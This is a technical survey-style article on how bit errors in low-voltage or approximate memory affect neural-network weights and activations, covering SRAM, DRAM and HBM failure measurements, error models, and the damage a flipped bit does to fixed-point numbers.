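# Bit errors in neural-network weights and activations held in low-voltage or approximate memory

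## Why networks are run on memory that makes mistakes

A bit flip, or bit error, is a stored 0 that a chip reads back as 1, or a stored 1 that it reads back as 0. Manufacturers choose the voltage and timing of memory chips so that this almost never happens, but those settings use extra energy. Engineers deliberately run approximate memory outside its reliable settings to save energy or time, accepting some wrong bits in return. This suits neural networks because they read huge amounts of stored data and often give the right answer even when some of their numbers are off. But as the share of wrong bits grows, a network's accuracy falls slowly at first and then abruptly.

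### What a network stores, and where

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many small units, or neurons. In the notation of Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *MATIC*, a study of a low-voltage chip for neural networks, a neuron computes something of this form:

z = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the neuron's weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The x's and z's are the activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. In image networks, activations are also called feature maps. *EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa and colleagues, 2019) counts a layer's weights, input feature maps and output feature maps as the three kinds of data that it loads from or stores to memory. Bit errors can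 occur in any of them.

Two main kinds of memory hold these numbers. SRAM is fast and sits on the processor chip, but it takes up so much room that a chip has little of it. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, usually on separate chips. It is much denser and slower than SRAM, and the system has to refresh the charge regularly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed next to the processor in the same package. Some designs also use embedded DRAM (eDRAM), which stores charge in cells on the processor chip and is denser than SRAM.

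The type of memory that holds a network's data depends mostly on the data's size. The MATIC chip has 9 KB of SRAM, and its eight processing units keep the weights of very small networks in their own local banks. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 take 16 GB at 16 bits each, far more than fits on a chip (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that current data-centre processors rely on HBM for this reason, and that Cerebras and Groq, two companies that filled whole chips with SRAM to avoid DRAM, later had to add external DRAM. Activations can outgrow SRAM too. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, one group of short-lived activations needs about 32 MB, according to Zhang and Fong (2026), in *SHIELD*, while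 typical chips for phones and laptops have 1 to 8 MB of SRAM. Zhang and Fong's design puts those activations in eDRAM.

Weights and activations also differ in how long they stay in memory. Weights remain there for as long as the model is in use, and the processor reads them repeatedly, for example each time a language model generates a token, or word fragment. A faulty cell can therefore give a weight the same wrong value for every input. Most activations are discarded almost immediately. Zhang and Fong timed the short-lived ones in several language models on an Nvidia H100 processor and found that none had to last longer than 1.5 milliseconds.

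Most activations are needed only briefly, but the key-value cache keeps activations for all the earlier tokens of a text so that the model need not compute them again. The cache grows with every token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 537 MB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is larger than the weights. An error in the cache can disturb everything the model writes afterwards. How long data stay in memory also matters because charge leaks away between refreshes, and data needed for only a millisecond may not need a refresh at all.

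### Why memory uses so much energy

Moving data takes much more energy than doing arithmetic on it. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules for one arithmetic operation and 11.68 picojoules for each bit moved from HBM. Fetching a single 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, as much as some 360 operations. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) similarly estimates that a DRAM access takes roughly 200 times the energy of one multiply-and-add, and an SRAM access roughly 10 times.

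Designers reduce the imbalance by using each fetched number several times before discarding it. This works well for convolutional image networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in a picture, but poorly for language models that write one token at a time and for the dense layers at the end of many classifiers, where Kim and colleagues note that each weight is typically unique.

Memory's share of energy use varies by system. Koppula and colleagues cite earlier accelerators (chips built specifically for neural networks) in which DRAM used 30 to 80% of system energy. Even without DRAM traffic, on-chip memory can use much of the power. Kim and colleagues cite a design in which the SRAM for weights alone could use more than 50% of system power.

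Both figures are old, and recent ones for data-centre hardware are lower. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), a design study of accelerators for language models, puts memory at no more than 6% of power while the system processes a long prompt and no more than 33% while it writes the answer. The calculation assumes that the processor draws a constant 792 watts, which is an upper bound. Much of the processor is idle during writing, so memory's real share in that phase may be higher. The case for saving memory energy is stronger for small, memory-heavy devices than for a large processor at full load.

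SRAM also uses energy when idle, because current leaks through its transistors. In the simulations in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), the size of the on-chip SRAM largely determined the total energy of running a language model, because of this leakage. Zhang and Fong report that a 2 MB block leaks 452 milliwatts in SRAM and 0.95 milliwatts in the eDRAM array, not counting the power needed to refresh the eDRAM.

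### Why lowering the voltage pays

The power that a memory draws while it works, its dynamic power, follows a short formula:

P = α × C × f × V²

A circuit's dynamic power is αCV²f, where C is the capacitance the circuit has to charge, α is the fraction of it that switches, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, a 10% cut in voltage removes about 19% of dynamic power without slowing the clock.

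In *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021), Nabavi Larimi, Cristal Kestelman and colleagues tested the formula on real HBM chips rated at 1.2 volts. Down to 0.98 volts they saw no errors, and power fell by a factor of 1.5, as the square of the voltage predicts. At 0.85 volts power fell by a factor of 2.3, more than the predicted 2.0, because some bits had become stuck at 0 or 1 and the chip no longer used energy to switch them. Idle HBM still drew nearly a third of its full-load power, which limits the total saving.

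The range between 1.2 and 0.98 volts is the guardband, a margin that manufacturers leave so that every chip works under the worst conditions. Its lower end is the minimum safe voltage, or V_min, the lowest supply voltage at which a given memory shows no errors. V_min is specific to each memory and is often far below the rated voltage. The SRAM on the MATIC chip, rated at 0.9 volts, showed its first errors at 0.53 volts at room temperature. Some authors use the term for a whole accelerator. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020), which tests reprogrammable chips running image classifiers, uses V_min for the lowest voltage without any loss of accuracy. This was 0.57 volts on average, against a rating of 0.85 volts.

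Undervolting means running a chip or memory below its rated voltage. V_min is the lowest voltage at which this causes no errors, and from here on "undervolting" means going below it. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, estimate that if a network can tolerate errors in 1% of bits, its SRAM can use about 30% less energy per access than at V_min. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, cite measurements on another SRAM in which accepting the same error rate saved 71.6% of dynamic power and 46.9% of static power. These savings are not directly comparable because the memories differ and the starting voltages may too. Errors multiply quickly below V_min in both memories, and Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, describe the same steep rise in SRAM, DRAM and several newer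 memory types.

Besides lowering the voltage, engineers can shorten the waiting times that DRAM needs for a reliable read, which mainly increases speed, or refresh the stored charge less often, which saves energy in DRAM and eDRAM. The cells that produce errors under these relaxed settings are called weak cells.

### How researchers express errors and their effects

The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of stored bits that the system reads wrongly. Papers write it as a percentage or a power of ten, so 0.01% and 10⁻⁴ both mean one wrong bit in ten thousand. Even low rates mean many errors. The main image classifier of Stutz and colleagues has 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, or 44 million bits, so a BER of 1% flips about 440,000 of them.

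Some studies instead report a per-word fault rate, the probability that a stored number contains a flipped bit, which isn't interchangeable with the BER. With independent errors at a BER of 1%, about 7.7% of 8-bit numbers contain at least one flip, and the percentage is higher for longer numbers. Error-correcting codes don't eliminate the problem, because a common type can repair only one flip per 64-bit word, and at a 1% BER, 13.5% of such words have two or more.

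Clean error is the share of test examples that a network gets wrong when its memory is perfect, and robust error is the share it gets wrong once bit errors occur. Because robust error depends on which bits flip, Stutz and colleagues average it over 50 random patterns of flips and report the spread. One of their 8-bit classifiers, trained without bit errors, had a clean error of 4.32% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a robust error of 32.05% at a bit error rate of 1%.

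The tolerable BER is the highest bit error rate at which accuracy stays within a stated margin, so it means little without that margin. Koppula and colleagues require accuracy within 1% of the original network's. Language models have no single accuracy, so researchers often use perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Zhang and Fong set their limit at a 3% increase in perplexity. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) allow only a 1% increase, or a loss of one percentage point of accuracy for classifiers, when they decide which bits of a number can go without protection.

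### Faults of other kinds

Memory errors from low voltage are easy to confuse with other hardware faults. Timing errors occur in arithmetic circuits when low voltage slows the logic so much that a sum isn't ready when the clock ticks. *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) studies these errors, as does *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026), which considers logic at reduced voltage while the SRAM stays at a stable 0.7 volts. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory that works normally, and writing the bit again repairs it, whereas a cell too weak for its voltage tends to fail each time. Deliberate attacks flip a few bits chosen to do the most damage, whereas undervolting flips many bits regardless of their importance.

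The terms used in papers do not always follow these distinctions. "Soft errors" usually means transient faults, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies the term to both computing circuits and memory. But Gao and colleagues also use it for errors in approximate memory.

### Kinds of evidence

Most studies cover only part of the path from supply voltage to network accuracy. Chip measurements cover the beginning. Nabavi Larimi and colleagues filled their HBM with ones or zeros, lowered the voltage in steps of 10 millivolts, read everything back and counted the wrong bits, 130 times at each step. Testing a particular chip to map which cells fail at which settings is called profiling. It gives the BER at each voltage for the chips tested, but not accuracy, because no network is run.

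The average change in a weight or a sum can also be calculated from the bit error rate and the number format. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) contains such a derivation, which assumes that every bit flips independently with the same probability. A result like this holds for any network that fits the assumptions, and it explains why some formats are more affected by bit errors than others. It does not exactly predict the effects of real failures that are clustered, such as the loss of a whole row of cells.

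Most accuracy figures come from fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose, usually in software, and running the network on its test examples. This takes little effort and works for any network at any bit error rate, including rates that no available chip would produce. Its weakness is that the results depend on how closely the flipped bits match real faults. *MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and Ergin, 2021) compared purely random injection with faults from real undervolted SRAM and found differences of up to 23.2%. A model built from the real faults came within 6.21%.

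Running a network on an undervolted chip needs no error model and is the only direct test of the whole path from reduced voltage to network accuracy. The results hold for the chips tested, which often run small networks. When arithmetic circuits share the reduced voltage, it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy is due to memory.

To test how far they can raise the bit error rate (BER) a network tolerates, researchers train it with bit errors present, or protect only the bits that matter most, and then measure accuracy again. Koppula and colleagues raised the tolerable BER of their networks by a factor of 5 to 10 by retraining them for a particular DRAM. Such a gain is shown only for the errors used in training, and further tests are needed to find out whether it holds on a different chip or at a different voltage.

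## Measurements on memory chips: how many bits fail, and where

Manufacturing leaves small random differences, known as process variation, between the transistors and capacitors in a memory chip's cells, so some cells stop working at a higher voltage than others. As the voltage falls, more cells fail, starting with the weakest. The type of failure depends on how the cell stores its bit.

### How an SRAM cell fails

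The standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop so that each inverter's output is the other's input. The loop has two stable states, one for each bit value, and stays in one of them as long as it has power. The other two transistors connect the loop to a pair of wires, the bitlines, when the chip reads or writes the cell.

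Kim and colleagues trace low-voltage read failures to a mismatch between the transistors of this loop. The mismatch makes each cell tip more easily into one state, its preferred state. At the rated voltage, a read disturbs the loop too little to flip it, but the loop tolerates less disturbance as the voltage falls. Each cell has a voltage below which a read flips it if it holds the opposite of its preferred state. The cell then stays flipped, so later reads return the same wrong value. A cell that already holds its preferred state still reads correctly.

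The share of failing cells is larger than the bit error rate (BER) because a failing cell that already holds the value it prefers causes no error. If half the failing cells prefer 0 and half prefer 1, and the data are an even mix of zeros and ones, the BER is about half the share of failing cells.

SRAM cells can fail in other ways too. In an access-time failure, the cell drives the bitlines too slowly, so the chip reads them too early. In a write failure, the new value does not replace the old one, and in a hold failure, an idle cell loses its bit. *A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages* (2022) simulated a 28-nanometre SRAM (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing generations). In the simulations, read-induced flips were several orders of magnitude rarer than access-time failures, and no hold failures occurred between 0.2 and 0.6 volts.

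That ranking differs from that of Kim and colleagues, who treat read-induced flips as the main type of failure. Clock speed may explain the difference. Access-time failures disappear when the chip allows more time for each read, and the MATIC chip ran at 17.8 MHz at its lowest voltages, compared with 250 MHz at its rated voltage.

### How DRAM and eDRAM cells fail

A DRAM cell has one capacitor and one transistor. The cells in a column share a bitline, and the cells in a row share a wordline, the wire that switches their transistors on. Before a read, the chip sets the bitlines to half the supply voltage, a step called precharge. It then activates the row, which connects each capacitor to its bitline and shifts the bitline's voltage slightly up or down. A sense amplifier detects the shift and amplifies it to a full 1 or 0. Sensing drains the capacitors, so the amplified voltage has to recharge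 them before the chip can close the row.

The memory controller waits a fixed time for each step instead of checking whether the step has finished. In DDR3L, a low-voltage type of DRAM, the usual waits are 13 nanoseconds for activation, 35 for activation and recharging together, and 13 for precharge. Chang, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips*, simulated the bitline during these steps. They treated the bitline as readable once it reached 75% of the supply voltage, and the row as ready to close once the bitline reached 98%. The lower the supply voltage, the longer the bitline took to reach either level. If the controller keeps the usual waits at a lower voltage, it reads some bitlines too early and gets wrong bits from the slowest cells. Shortening the waits at full voltage causes errors for the same reason.

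Experiments on real modules supported this explanation. When Chang and colleagues lengthened the waits by 2.5 nanoseconds or more at voltages just below V_min, the errors disappeared. Below 1.1 volts, however, modules from one manufacturer made errors at every wait up to 20 nanoseconds, and waits of more than 50 nanoseconds did not help in the few modules they tested this way. The researchers suspect that at these voltages bits flip on the wires between the memory and the controller.

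DRAM cells can also lose bits by leaking charge between refreshes, which normally come every 64 milliseconds. A lower supply voltage puts less charge in each capacitor, which could make cells lose their bits sooner. Chang and colleagues tested this by writing ones to every cell, switching refresh off and reading the data back after a delay. No module lost a bit within 256 milliseconds. After 2,048 milliseconds at 20°C, the average 2 GB module had lost 66 bits at 1.35 volts and 75 at 1.15 volts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Heat had a much larger effect, raising the counts to 2,510 and 2,641 at 70°C. The highest count is about one bit in 6.5 million.

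Embedded DRAM (eDRAM) loses its charge much faster. *Kelle* (Xia and Zhang, 2025), a design for running language models on small devices, uses a three-transistor eDRAM cell that holds its data for 45 microseconds, about 1/1,400 of the standard DRAM refresh interval. Each refresh reads the cell and writes the value back. If the refresh comes too late, a cell that has leaked too much charge gives the wrong bit. In Xia and Zhang's simulations of a device with 8 MB of eDRAM, refreshing every 45 microseconds took up to 46% of total energy, which is a strong reason to refresh less often and accept some errors. They estimate how many errors this causes from an earlier study's curve, which gives the percentage of failed bits at each refresh interval for 65-nanometre eDRAM at 105°C. The curve describes a hot chip of an old generation, and cooler chips would probably hold their data longer.

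### How researchers profile a memory

Profiling follows much the same procedure for every memory. The tester writes a known pattern at a fixed temperature, reads it back and compares the two. For each mismatch, a full profile records the address, the bit position and the direction of the flip (0 to 1 or 1 to 0). Reading again shows whether the same cells fail every time. The tester then lowers the voltage by a small step, often 10 or 25 millivolts, and repeats the process until the memory stops responding.

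The data pattern affects which errors a test can find. A pattern of all ones reveals only 1-to-0 flips, and all zeros only 0-to-1 flips, so Nabavi Larimi and colleagues used both. For DRAM, Chang and colleagues wrote one pattern to a row and its inverse to the next. If precharge is cut short, the bitlines still carry a trace of the previous row's values, which would make identical data in the next row easier to read than real data.

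Most testers store less than a full profile. In the HBM study, Nabavi Larimi and colleagues kept simple counts because the connection to the host computer was slow compared with the memory. Their 130 repetitions gave a 7% margin of error at 90% confidence. For *DPCS*, a study of low-voltage processor caches, Gottscho, BanaiyanMofrad and colleagues (2015) ran their tests with a small microcontroller and logged faulty bytes instead of faulty bits. A count is enough to calculate the BER but not to identify which weights a particular chip would corrupt.

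### Error rates in SRAM

On the 65-nanometre MATIC chip, the first failures appeared at 0.53 volts. Kim and colleagues found that 38% of the cells failed at 0.50 volts and that all reads failed near 0.4 volts.

The first failure comes from the weakest cell on the chip, and a larger memory is more likely to contain a very weak one. Kim and colleagues cite a 64-kilobit, 45-nanometre memory that began to fail at about 0.66 volts. Most cells are much stronger than the weakest, so V_min alone gives little idea of how a typical cell behaves. The error rate climbs steeply below V_min because each further drop in voltage causes cells of a more common strength to fail.

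Stutz and colleagues estimated energy savings by combining measured error rates with the energy per access from circuit simulation at a constant clock speed. They measured errors on 32 SRAM arrays of 4 KB each from a 14-nanometre accelerator chip, counting a failure whenever a cell returned the opposite of the bit written to it and averaging over all cells. The BER rose exponentially as the voltage dropped below V_min. They also profiled three chips in more detail. One had a BER of 0.136% at the highest of three voltages, 1.01% at the next and 4.707% at the lowest.

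*On Characterizing Near-Threshold SRAM Failures in FinFET Technology* (Ganapathy, Kalamatianos and colleagues, 2017), another 14-nanometre study, reported more reassuring results from a large sample of test chips at clock speeds of up to 1 GHz. Cells began to fail only when the voltage was at least 15% below the rated value. At 32.5% below it, more than 95% of memory lines had at most one failure, which a standard error-correcting code can repair. Such codes leave many errors uncorrected at a BER of 1%, so they can handle the errors just below V_min but not those at lower voltages, where the BER rises steeply.

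In reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), the on-chip SRAM stops working before its error rate gets high. *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (2019) reports a rated voltage of 1 volt and an average guardband of 39%. The chips crashed at about 0.54 volts, and just above that point the worst board had 652 faults per megabit, a BER of about 0.06%. In *LEGaTO* (2019), a project on energy-efficient computing, three other boards had 254, 153 and 60 faults per megabit at their lowest working voltages. The boards with 254 and 60 faults were two samples of the same model. Studying a BER of 1% on these FPGAs therefore requires injecting errors.

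Some published error rates come from simulation alone. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026), a study of wireless signal processing, uses a simulated six-transistor cell whose error rate is about 1.5% at 0.8 volts and 0.25% at 1.0 volt. The rate rises sixfold as the voltage drops by 200 millivolts, a much slower increase than the one measured on the MATIC chip. The cells differ, but a simulated curve is a weak guide to how far a designer can safely lower a real chip's voltage.

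### Error rates in DRAM

Chang and colleagues tested 124 DDR3L chips, rated for 1.35 volts, on 31 modules from three manufacturers that together held more than 90% of the market. Most modules from one manufacturer made their first errors just below 1.30 volts, while all those from another still worked at 1.15 volts. Modules from the same manufacturer differed much less. These thresholds are somewhat pessimistic because the team had already cut the activation and precharge waits from 13.75 to 10 nanoseconds, the shortest that worked at full voltage. They mainly measured the share of 64-byte blocks with at least one wrong bit, rather than the bit error rate.

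In the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nabavi Larimi and colleagues tested, the first wrong bits appeared at 0.97 volts. Their number grew exponentially as the voltage fell, and at about 0.84 volts practically every bit was faulty. Below 0.81 volts the memory stopped responding, and it worked again only after the team raised the voltage and switched the memory off and on. The team tested two stacks in a single device, at about 35°C.

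Koppula and colleagues profiled eight modules of DDR4, a newer generation of DRAM, at reduced voltage and with shortened waits. They used the measurements mainly to build statistical models of where the errors fall. Researchers can use these models to simulate a memory they don't have, or one that would be too slow for training a network.

### Models of where the errors fall

Koppula and colleagues proposed four error models, numbered 0 to 3. Each has one parameter for how many cells are weak and at least one more for how often a weak cell gives a wrong bit. Stutz and colleagues used a model with only one parameter.

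| Model | Where errors fall | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Error Model 0 (Koppula and colleagues) | Evenly at random across a bank, a large block of DRAM | P, the share of weak cells; F_A, the probability of an error in a weak cell |
| Error Model 1 | More in some columns than in others | P_B and F_B, the same two numbers for each bitline B |
| Error Model 2 | More in some rows than in others | P_W and F_W, the same two numbers for each wordline W |
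| Error Model 3 | Evenly at random, but at a rate that depends on the stored bit | P; F_V1 for weak cells that hold a 1; F_V0 for weak cells that hold a 0 |
| Uniform model (Stutz and colleagues) | Evenly at random across all stored bits | p, the bit error rate |

Models 1 and 2 reflect the layout of DRAM. A weak sense amplifier affects a whole column, and the distance between a row and its sense amplifiers affects how quickly the row's bits arrive.

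In Error Model 0, the expected bit error rate is simply

BER = P × F_A

If 2% of cells are weak and each gives a wrong bit half the time, the BER is 1%. It is also 1% if 1% of cells are weak and always fail. In the second case every read returns the same wrong bits, while in the first the errors change from read to read. In Error Model 3 the rate also depends on the data. If a share s of the stored bits are ones,

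BER = P × (s × F_V1 + (1 − s) × F_V0)

so two networks stored in the same memory can have different error rates.

Koppula and colleagues use maximum likelihood estimation to choose an error model for a particular memory. For each model, they find the parameter values that make the exact set of errors found in profiling most probable, then select the model that gives those errors the highest probability. When two models score almost equally, they choose Error Model 0 if it is one of them, because software can inject its errors 1.3 times faster. They consider it a reasonable stand-in for Model 1 when the columns have nearly the same share of weak cells and their error probabilities differ by less than 0.05, and for Model 2 when the same holds for the rows.

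Later work has not always kept those conditions. In *EnforceSNN*, a study of networks that compute with brief pulses, Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2023) use only Error Model 0. They argue that it is fast and approximates the other three models, including Model 3, for which Koppula and colleagues gave no such condition. Using only Model 0 leaves out any difference between rows, between columns, or between 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips.

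In the uniform model of Stutz and colleagues, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for every bit of every weight and flips the bit if u ≤ p. Flips in either direction are equally likely. To simulate a lower voltage, the program raises p and keeps the same random numbers, so every bit that was wrong stays wrong and more bits become wrong. A fresh set of random numbers represents another chip or another memory array.

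Stutz and colleagues also describe their model with two parameters, the probability that a cell is faulty and the probability that a faulty cell gives a wrong bit when the chip accesses it. They set the second to 100%, the worst case. They did not model rows, columns or directions because this requires detailed measurements of each chip and risks fitting the model to a few particular memories.

### Do the same cells keep failing?

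The uniform model depends on errors at one voltage persisting at all lower voltages. Gottscho and colleagues call this the fault inclusion property and define it with a function f_i(v), which equals 1 if cell i is faulty at voltage v and 0 if it is not. The property holds if

f_i(v) ≥ f_i(u) whenever v ≤ u

The property was tested on four 45-nanometre chips, each with two 8 KB banks of SRAM. The voltage was lowered from 1 volt in 25-millivolt steps, and the test was repeated five times. After allowance for noise, the faulty locations were consistent and the property held. The chips ran at 20 MHz to keep timing faults in the surrounding circuits out of the results, so the test does not cover memory at full speed.

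A faulty cell may not fail on every read, even at a fixed voltage. Yüksel and colleagues found that the number and location of faults in their FPGA memories were mostly the same from run to run. Stutz and colleagues also describe most errors on their profiled chips as persistent, but in their table of error rates, persistent errors made up only about 45% of the total on the first chip and between 7% and 35% on the other two, depending on the voltage. The assumption that a faulty cell always fails therefore looks like a simplification for these chips. It matters most for methods that train a network around a fixed map of faults.

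### Clusters

Bit errors in some SRAM arrays are roughly random and independent. On one of the chips that Stutz and colleagues profiled, the errors looked evenly scattered, but on another they lined up along columns. Faults in FPGA memory can be spread very unevenly. At one board's lowest working voltage, Yüksel and colleagues counted 23,706 faults, all in 10.2% of its memory blocks. Their fault maps also differed greatly between boards of the same model, so a map of one board is of little use for another.

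Errors cluster more strongly in DRAM. Chang and colleagues found that, one voltage step below V_min, errors in one manufacturer's modules were concentrated in certain rows across several banks. In another manufacturer's modules, errors spread through some banks and were absent from others. Manufacturing differences or the way power reaches different parts of the chip could explain this, but the team could not check because the circuit designs are secret.

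The errors also clustered within small groups of bits. DRAM sends data in units of 64 bits, and most of the faulty units contained more than two wrong bits. If errors were independent and rare, nearly all faulty units would have a single wrong bit. This is the clearest measured evidence against using the uniform model for undervolted DRAM, and it means ordinary error-correcting codes would repair little.

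Because errors cluster, designers can keep data out of the bad regions. The HBM that Nabavi Larimi and colleagues tested has 32 separately controlled sections of 256 MB. At 0.95 volts, seven of them had no errors, and using only those would cut power by a factor of 1.6. An application that needs half the memory and can accept a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ could run at 0.90 volts and cut power by a factor of about 1.8.

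### Which way bits flip

Koppula and colleagues measured DDR3 modules from three manufacturers and found that 1-to-0 flips were more likely than 0-to-1 flips when they lowered the voltage, but less likely when they shortened the activation wait. They introduced Error Model 3 to account for these differences.

Other chips behaved differently. Koppula and colleagues describe earlier DRAM results, including those of Chang and colleagues, as similar to their own. But Chang and colleagues concluded that the data pattern had no consistent effect on the error rate, and no statistically significant effect at most voltages. In undervolted HBM, 0-to-1 flips were on average 21% more frequent than 1-to-0 flips, although the first errors, at 0.97 volts, were 1-to-0. In two of Stutz and colleagues' three SRAM chips, 0-to-1 flips were 3 to 5.5 times as frequent as 1-to-0 flips, while the third chip had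 slightly more 1-to-0 flips.

The direction of bit flips therefore seems to depend on the particular memory, and a rule taken from one type may be wrong for another. The uniform model's equal split is a reasonable default for an unmeasured chip, but it would have been far off for two of these three SRAM chips.

### Temperature and ageing

A fault map is valid only near the temperature at which it was measured. Koppula and colleagues note that DRAM errors increase with heat and build a separate error model for each operating temperature. Chang and colleagues heated 13 of their modules from 20°C to 70°C and found that the effect varied by manufacturer. One manufacturer's modules did not measurably change, while another's needed a precharge wait of 12.5 nanoseconds instead of 10, even at the rated voltage.

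Undervolted SRAM can have fewer bit errors at higher temperatures. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020), a study of hardware safety margins, tested FPGA boards in a heat chamber. The fault rate on one board fell by a factor of more than three when the temperature rose by 30°C. The size of the effect varied so much between boards that one with 156% more faults than another at 50°C had 11.6% fewer at 80°C. In simulations from *A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages*, write failures also became much more common below 25°C. Profiling SRAM in a warm room may therefore underestimate its errors in the cold, whereas DRAM errors usually increase with heat.

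A chip can get around the problem by adjusting its own voltage. In each weight memory, Kim and colleagues picked eight cells that were on the verge of failing and had a small controller check them regularly. When one failed, the controller raised the SRAM voltage in steps of 1 millivolt, and when all eight worked, it lowered the voltage. The team ran this system from −15°C to 90°C.

The effect of ageing is harder to assess. Koppula and colleagues list ageing among the causes of changing error patterns and propose reprofiling the memory from time to time. In their tests, the errors in real DRAM modules stayed stable over days of continuous use, as long as the temperature stayed within 5°C of the profiling temperature. The tests were too short to show wear over years of service, so how often a chip would need a new profile remains unknown from this work.

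## What one flipped bit does to a stored number

The harm from a wrong bit depends on its position in the stored number and on the number's format. A single flip can change a weight by less than a thousandth of its value or multiply it by 65,536. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change for any bit in any format.

### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point format stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Stutz and colleagues use a common scheme of this kind. A weight w lies between −q_max and q_max, and the memory holds it as an m-bit integer v:

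v = ⌊w / Δ⌋, with Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1)

The brackets mean rounding down. The chip multiplies v by the step Δ to get the weight back. The interval from −q_max to q_max is the quantization range, and q_max is normally the largest absolute weight in the group.

The integer is in two's complement, the usual code for signed integers. In 8 bits, the places are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so flipping a bit changes v by the value of its place. If q_max is 1, the step is 1/127, or about 0.008. A weight of 0.3 then becomes the integer 38, which is stored as 00100110. The table shows what single flips do to it.

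| Flipped bit | Integer | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.299 | 0 |
| Lowest (worth 1) | 39 | 0.307 | +0.008 |
| Fifth-lowest (worth 16) | 54 | 0.425 | +0.126 |
| Second-highest (worth 64) | 102 | 0.803 | +0.504 |
| Highest, the sign bit (worth −128) | −90 | −0.709 | −1.008 |

The highest bits cause almost all the error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* shows that if each bit of a B-bit integer flips independently with probability p, the variance of the change (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)(4^B − 1)/3. For 8 bits, the sign bit accounts for 75% of this variance, the next bit for 19%, and the other six together for 6%.

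At a BER of 1% and a q_max of 1, the typical change in a weight is about 0.12, which is large because most weights are much smaller than q_max. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues compared the damage with ordinary rounding error in an 8-bit classifier. After rounding, the weights' signal-to-noise ratio was 33.6 decibels, so the weights had roughly 2,300 times the power of the rounding error. With 1% bit errors, the ratio was −0.65 decibels, so the errors had slightly more power than the weights.

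### Why the quantization range matters

The change caused by flipping a given bit is proportional to q_max, so a wider range makes every flip more harmful. A single unusually large weight can therefore worsen bit errors throughout its layer. Suppose that a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, except for one weight of 4. That weight raises q_max from 0.5 to 4, so a flipped sign bit changes any weight in the layer by about 4 instead of about 0.5.

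If the whole network shares one range, the layer with the largest weights sets the step for every layer. Stutz and colleagues found that the first convolutional layer and the last layer usually have much wider ranges than the rest. Per-layer quantization limits the damage by giving each layer its own q_max.

An asymmetric range, from q_min to q_max, can be narrower still. If a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.5, a symmetric range has to run from −0.5 to 0.5, a width of 1. An asymmetric range is only 0.6 wide, so every flip changes the stored weight by 40% less. The software first maps the asymmetric range onto −1 to 1 and then applies the same formula.

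In an asymmetric range, the sign bit of the integer no longer matches the sign of the weight. If all weights lie between 0.2 and 0.6, the integer 0 stands for 0.4, and a positive weight of 0.3 has a negative integer. A 0-to-1 flip lowers the weight if it hits the sign bit and raises it in any other position. Stutz and colleagues therefore add 127 to each 8-bit integer and store the result without a sign, so that a 0-to-1 flip always raises the weight. The byte 01111111 stands for 127 in both codes, but flipping its first bit gives −1 in the signed code and 255 in the unsigned code.

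In one study, networks withstood high error rates better with unsigned integers, and the researchers believe the mismatched sign bit is the reason. The size of the change cannot explain the result, because flipping the first bit of a weight at the top of the range lowers it by 128 steps whether its code is signed (127) or unsigned (254). When flips in both directions are equally likely, the two codes should produce nearly the same errors, so the cause of the difference remains unclear. The choice of code would matter more in a memory that mostly flips bits in one direction.

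Software often drops the fractional part of w/Δ instead of rounding to the nearest integer. In tests by Stutz and colleagues at a bit error rate of 2.5%, rounding to the nearest integer reduced the average absolute error by only 2% in 8-bit weights, but by about 67% in 4-bit weights, which have a much coarser step.

### Fewer bits and shared scales

*From Arithmetic to Logic* ranks formats with fewer bits as more resistant to flips, because the largest possible error in an integer, measured in quantization steps, grows with its number of bits. But when the range stays the same, fewer bits also mean larger steps, and the advantage disappears. If each bit flips with a small probability p and q_max is 1, the variance of a weight's error is about 1.35p for 8 bits and 1.73p for 4 bits. Flipping a one-bit weight, which stands for −1 or +1, always changes it by 2.

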